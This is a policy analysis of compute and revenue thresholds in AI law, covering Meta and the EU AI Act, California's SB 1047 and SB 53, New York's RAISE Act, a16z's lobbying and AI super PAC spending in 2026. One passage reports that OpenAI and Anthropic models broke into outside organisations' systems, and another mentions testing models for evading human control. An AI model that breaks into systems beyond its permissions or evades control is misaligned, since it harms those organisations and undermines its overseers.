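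Meta has also returned to releasing open-weight models, which developers can download and run themselves. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Muse Glimmer is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that does not exclude users by country.

Between 2024 and 2026, the AI Act became more demanding for Meta, while the privacy dispute eased. After nearly a year of talks with regulators, Meta brought a text-only assistant to 41 European countries in 2025, and multimodal models followed. If the Act had been the main obstacle, Meta would likely have become more reluctant to release models in Europe. Competition may also have encouraged the releases, since Meta's rivals were already selling multimodal models there.

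It is unclear whether Muse Spark crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Meta says only that the training data included more than 10 trillion tokens each for text, for images and video, and for audio. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a downloadable version with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Training that version on 30 trillion tokens would take about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and training it on 40 trillion would take just over 10^25. Since 30 trillion is the minimum, and later reinforcement learning would add more compute, the model could well be above the threshold.

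Open weights would not help Meta much in that case. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Meta has not changed its mind about the code. In its training summary, last updated in July 2026, it says it is not a signatory, and it was still missing from the Commission's list in September. The summary is also an example of how Meta complies without signing. It uses the required headings but gives little detail under some of them. In the field for the most relevant domain names its crawlers visited, Meta lists none and refers readers to a page for developers.

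### Has refusing the code cost Meta anything?

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk were also asked about their duties under Article 55. The Commission also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and Meta did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether it was one of them. Virkkunen said the copyright requests went to developers that had published no training summary or had ignored informal questions. Meta has published a summary, though a thin one, so it is not in the first group.

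The companies that the Commission has named are both signatories. In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, after their models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Signing the code evidently does not protect a company from scrutiny after a serious incident, and no fine against Meta for breaching the GPAI rules has become public. (In June the Commission did order Meta to open WhatsApp to rival chatbots, as AFP reported in *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026), but that is a separate dispute.)

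### Meta's view of American rules

Meta has been more welcoming to California's SB 53 than to the European code. In September 2025, Meta spokesman Jim Cullinan told TechCrunch that the company supports regulation that balances guardrails with innovation. He called SB 53 a step in that direction, with room for improvement. He did not discuss its compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

The difference in tone fits Kaplan's complaint about overreach. Under SB 53, a large developer writes its own safety framework. It must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in its assessments, but it doesn't have to hire any.

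Meta has shown its preference for a single national rule mostly through lobbying. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that lobbyists for Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year freeze on state AI laws. The freeze would have stopped states from setting any compute threshold, including 10^26, so Meta's support for it doesn't show which threshold the company would accept in a federal law.

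## Why do investors oppose compute triggers?

Venture investors oppose compute thresholds mainly because they fund start-ups that want to build frontier models, and they fear that a fixed threshold will eventually cover those start-ups as well as Google and Meta. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) has argued this at the greatest length. It prefers thresholds based on revenue, and would rather have laws against harmful uses of AI than laws about how companies develop it. The revenue test in the three state laws addresses much of its concern about start-ups, but not its objection to regulating development.

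In August 2024 a16z had more than $35 billion in committed capital, and its funds held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. Its *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025) asked the federal government to give priority to start-ups, which the firm calls "Little Tech". In *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, said its funds run for ten years and would suffer if harms from AI crashed the market. That gives a16z some reason to care about safety, but it has a more immediate interest in sparing the companies it invests in compliance costs.

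### What SB 1047 would have covered

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California in February 2024. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered two kinds of model:

- a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a compute cost above $100 million;
- a model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a compute cost above $10 million.

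Developers would have calculated the cost of training from average cloud prices when training began. They would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the FLOP figures but not the dollar figures, which would have risen only with inflation.

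### a16z's case

a16z (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill's thresholds were "arbitrary and shifting". It called the $100 million test "largely meaningless", because even early-stage AI start-ups routinely spent more than that on training, and several of its own companies had raised well over $100 million. It also expected the number of covered models to at least triple within a year, since training compute was growing about fourfold annually.

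The letter was right about one gap in the fine-tuning test. The test had no dollar figure at the time, according to a California Assembly analysis, and legislators later added one of $10 million.

Its other claims about scope are weaker. Money raised from investors pays for salaries, data and many experiments, while the bill counted the compute used to train one model. The firm's later article, *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), estimates that as much as 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final training run. On that estimate, a start-up that spent $100 million developing a model might have spent only $10 million on the final run.

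a16z also misapplied the fine-tuning threshold. It wrote that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 FLOP, naming Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4. But that figure applied only to compute spent on fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. None of the three was made that way, and no model on the market had yet reached 10^26, so the bill would have covered none of them.

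Anjney Midha, then a general partner at the firm, made a broader argument in June in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (Midha, 2024). He compared training compute to the amount of steel in a car, which indicates roughly how big the car is but not much about what it can do. He wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and laws aimed at people who misuse models. He thought a dollar test had the same flaws as a FLOP test, and asked whether it would include researchers' salaries, data, human feedback and earlier training runs. The final bill settled most of these questions by counting only the cost of compute, at market prices, but it didn't specify how to treat failed runs.

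### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

Midha said that a fixed threshold would soon cover many more models, because algorithms were becoming more efficient and computing was getting cheaper. But these trends have opposite effects. Start-ups have reason to worry about cheaper computing, because it lets a small company afford 10^26 operations and so cross the threshold. More efficient algorithms let the company build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay below the threshold. This gives the public reason to worry, since the law might not cover a dangerous model.

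SB 1047's dollar test dealt with cheap computing better than Midha allowed. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $139 million and the bill applies. At $1, the same run costs about $69 million and the bill does not apply. The developer would have to use more than 1.44 × 10^26 operations for the model to be covered. Cheaper computing would have raised the effective threshold, which protects start-ups but makes little sense for safety, because a model is no less dangerous when chips are cheaper to rent.

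In its letter, a16z likened SB 1047 to export controls from the 1990s that would cover today's smartphones. The comparison is inexact because those controls were based on operations per second, while the bill's threshold was based on total operations. At the speed a16z gives for an iPhone 14, the phone would need about 200,000 years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

### Did the campaign misdescribe the bill?

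Critics accused a16z of misleading people about the bill's duties as well as its scope. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely singled out Midha's claim that developers would have to "prove" that their models couldn't possibly be used for hazardous purposes. The bill first required "reasonable assurance", which it said did not mean certainty, and later required reasonable care. This criticism is justified. The firm's own August letter quoted the reasonable assurance standard six weeks after Midha's interview.

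a16z also warned that developers of open-source models would have to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled. Wiener denied that the bill had ever required this, and legislators amended it to remove any doubt. The final text limits the shutdown duty to models the developer controls, so a16z's reading no longer had any basis, though the firm had pointed to wording that needed fixing.

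Y Combinator, which funds and trains very young start-ups, organised a letter in which dozens of founders claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false". An early version of the bill did require developers to certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, but simply failing to foresee misuse would not be perjury, which requires a knowingly false statement.

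Wiener's main reply on start-ups was that the dollar tests would exempt most of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill* (2024). The blogger thezvi added in *Guide to SB 1047* that officials could not lower the dollar figures without a new law. For the final version of the bill, that convincingly answers the charge that the thresholds would shift until they reached small companies.

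### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings or handled sensitive data.

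While a16z feared that the threshold would cover too many companies, Newsom feared that it would miss dangerous models. Acting on his concern could mean regulating start-ups that SB 1047 would not have covered. He also disagreed that California should leave the matter to Washington, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" while Congress failed to act.

Investors still got the veto they wanted, and a16z had lobbied hard for it. Lovely reports that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. Newsom then asked a group of academics to study frontier risks, among them Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill and whose company a16z had invested in. This doesn't show that lobbying decided the veto. The threshold alone was probably not decisive for Newsom, because a year later he signed SB 53, which had the same 10^26 figure but much lighter duties.

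### Which objections survive a revenue test?

By May 2025 a16z was recommending revenue as the best way to separate start-ups from large companies. Appenzeller and Perault argued that a company with enough revenue can pay for lawyers and auditors, while a start-up may spend heavily on training before it sells anything. They also thought training costs were too hard to attribute. In one example, DeepSeek fine-tuned a Llama model for probably less than $1,000, but the cost would be closer to $1 billion if it included the Meta and DeepSeek research behind the model.

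The investors cited proposals with very high revenue cutoffs, of $100 billion and $550 billion, and warned that a $5 million cutoff, as in a Colorado proposal, would catch many start-ups. In 2025, a $100 billion cutoff would have covered Google and Meta but exempted OpenAI and Anthropic. That exemption may be reasonable in a competition law, but it would be hard to justify in a frontier safety law because both companies are leading frontier developers.

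California's SB 53 sets a revenue threshold of $500 million, which a16z thought could still be too low. Its *What Counts as an AI Startup?* pointed to a company with few employees that reached $500 million in annualised revenue after about 15 months, and said the law would put such a company in the same category as Google. But the law does this only if the company also trains a model above 10^26 FLOP. A start-up that earns $500 million from software built on other companies' models has no duties under SB 53. The objection is also weak for a start-up that meets both tests, since such a company can presumably afford to publish a safety framework.

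The revenue test gives less protection to a small company that crosses 10^26 operations, because the basic duties still apply. California also dropped SB 1047's training-cost test, so more small companies will cross the threshold as chips get cheaper. Guido Appenzeller, an investing partner at a16z, calls any compute figure written into law "just a time bomb". He puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 4 × 10^15 operations per second, a thousand times that of chips ten years earlier. One H100 at full speed would take nearly 800 years to reach 10^26 operations. After another thousandfold gain, one chip would need less than ten months. The threshold therefore needs updating well before chips become that fast, but an outdated one would mostly require small developers to file transparency and incident reports, which are much less burdensome than the audits that a16z fears.

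Revenue also doesn't determine whose compute counts when a start-up builds on an open model. Appenzeller asked whether the total should include the original developer's computing operations, the start-up's own, or both. The original developer may not publish its figure, so the start-up may be unable to calculate the total.

Newsom's concern about small models also remains, and a revenue test makes it slightly worse. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory thought to be running large training runs without revenue. Under the state laws, it would escape the heavier duties however capable its models became. In comments to California's policy working group, the Institute for Law & AI accepted that compute thresholds go out of date but still preferred them for now, combined with other measures,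 to thresholds based on the developer. That seems right, because revenue shows whether a company can afford a duty but is almost no guide to how dangerous its models are.

Anyone who thinks the law should govern only harmful uses of AI will object to a compute trigger at any threshold. Perault told The Cognitive Revolution that safety documents might prevent very few incidents, and that fraud or attacks using AI should be punished like any others. His host, Nathan Labenz, replied that some harms are irreversible, so a penalty afterwards comes too late, and that without disclosure the public would not know what companies had built. Perault's doubts about safety documents are reasonable, but Labenz has the stronger argument, because a law against misuse does not help the public learn that a model is dangerous before someone misuses it.

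Another reason a more accurate threshold would not satisfy a16z is that the firm wants its start-ups to build frontier models. For this reason, Perault objected to the assumption that only five to ten companies will ever do so. The better a compute threshold tracks the frontier, the more reliably it will cover any start-up that gets there. Labenz thought the cost of training would limit the frontier to a few companies whatever the law did.

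### From the RAISE Act to a federal proposal

a16z next fought New York's RAISE Act. Perault complained that the $100 million in compute costs in its earlier version could build up over several years. At $25 million a model, a developer would reach it after four. (His example fits best with distilled models, since ordinary ones also had to pass 10^26 FLOP.)

The American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by a16z, led much of the opposition. Transformer found that the network had signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 and spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against RAISE and other state bills. Its Google ads against RAISE appeared more than six million times. Alex Bores, the state assembly member who wrote RAISE, said that Californian venture capital groups had declined to suggest detailed changes to his drafts and then spent money to defeat the bill.

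New York later switched to a revenue test, which brought its law closer to what a16z wanted. OpenAI had also lobbied for the state to align with California, so it is hard to tell how much a16z influenced the change.

a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published in December 2025, proposes that Congress regulate model development while states enforce laws against harmful uses within their borders. This extends an argument from the 2024 letter, in which a16z argued that SB 1047 unconstitutionally burdened trade between states. Under the plan, developers would publish basic facts about their models, such as who built them, when, and for what uses. A federal office would test models for national security risks, including help with biological weapons and the ability to evade human control. This is a change from 2024, when Midha called safety concerns "largely science fiction".

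The plan exempts "less powerful models" from the transparency rules but gives no way to identify them. For the exemption to work, a16z would need a way to measure how powerful a model is, and revenue does not measure that. The firm has criticised compute and training cost but has not proposed a substitute.

### Other investors

In October 2026, David Sacks, a venture investor who has advised President Trump on AI, attacked a draft federal bill written by Anthropic and objected to its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Politico had obtained the confidential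 draft and that an Anthropic spokesperson told Politico it contained "sensible policies".

Whether Sacks is right depends largely on the revenue or spending test attached to the compute threshold. Anthropic's public proposal in June paired the same compute figure with a test that few start-ups would meet. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* describes another approach, a 2026 federal draft that adds a lower revenue tier. Developers above the compute threshold would have basic duties once their annual revenue reached $50 million and heavier duties once it reached $500 million. The draft would exempt the low-revenue start-ups that the state laws still cover.

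Some investors have backed a law with a compute threshold. Transformer lists investors among the supporters of the RAISE Act in 2025, but it doesn't name them. In Europe, the large businesses behind the "Stop the Clock" letter asked for a delay, which is weak evidence that they opposed the 10^25 threshold.

### Spending on the 2026 elections

Investors and AI companies also spent money on federal elections, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. One super PAC, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with money from a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It wants a national framework that would override state rules, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026).

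A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with the network, on the condition that none of the money went to elections. Meta set up separate super PACs in 2025 for state races, including one in California.

Using federal election records, Sledge found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this on Bores, a congressional candidate in New York whom Leading the Future opposed and Public First supported. He lost in June, though he said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

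The networks then largely avoided close races, putting only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) says that by 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in hand. Leading the Future had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

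Most of the Republicans the AI groups backed in November lost, including the South Carolina candidate on whom they had spent the most in the general election (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called this "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it was hardly neutral, having spent the year opposing Leading the Future.

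The most striking totals combine AI with cryptocurrency. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine losses in the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side. White's later analysis, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), attributes about $170 million of the combined $250 million to crypto groups, leaving roughly $80 million for AI. Crypto groups alone spent $69.5 million on the losing side of general election races, so most of the losing money was theirs. The Bores primary is more telling for AI regulation, because the AI networks spent the most there and a candidate who had written a frontier AI law was on the ballot.
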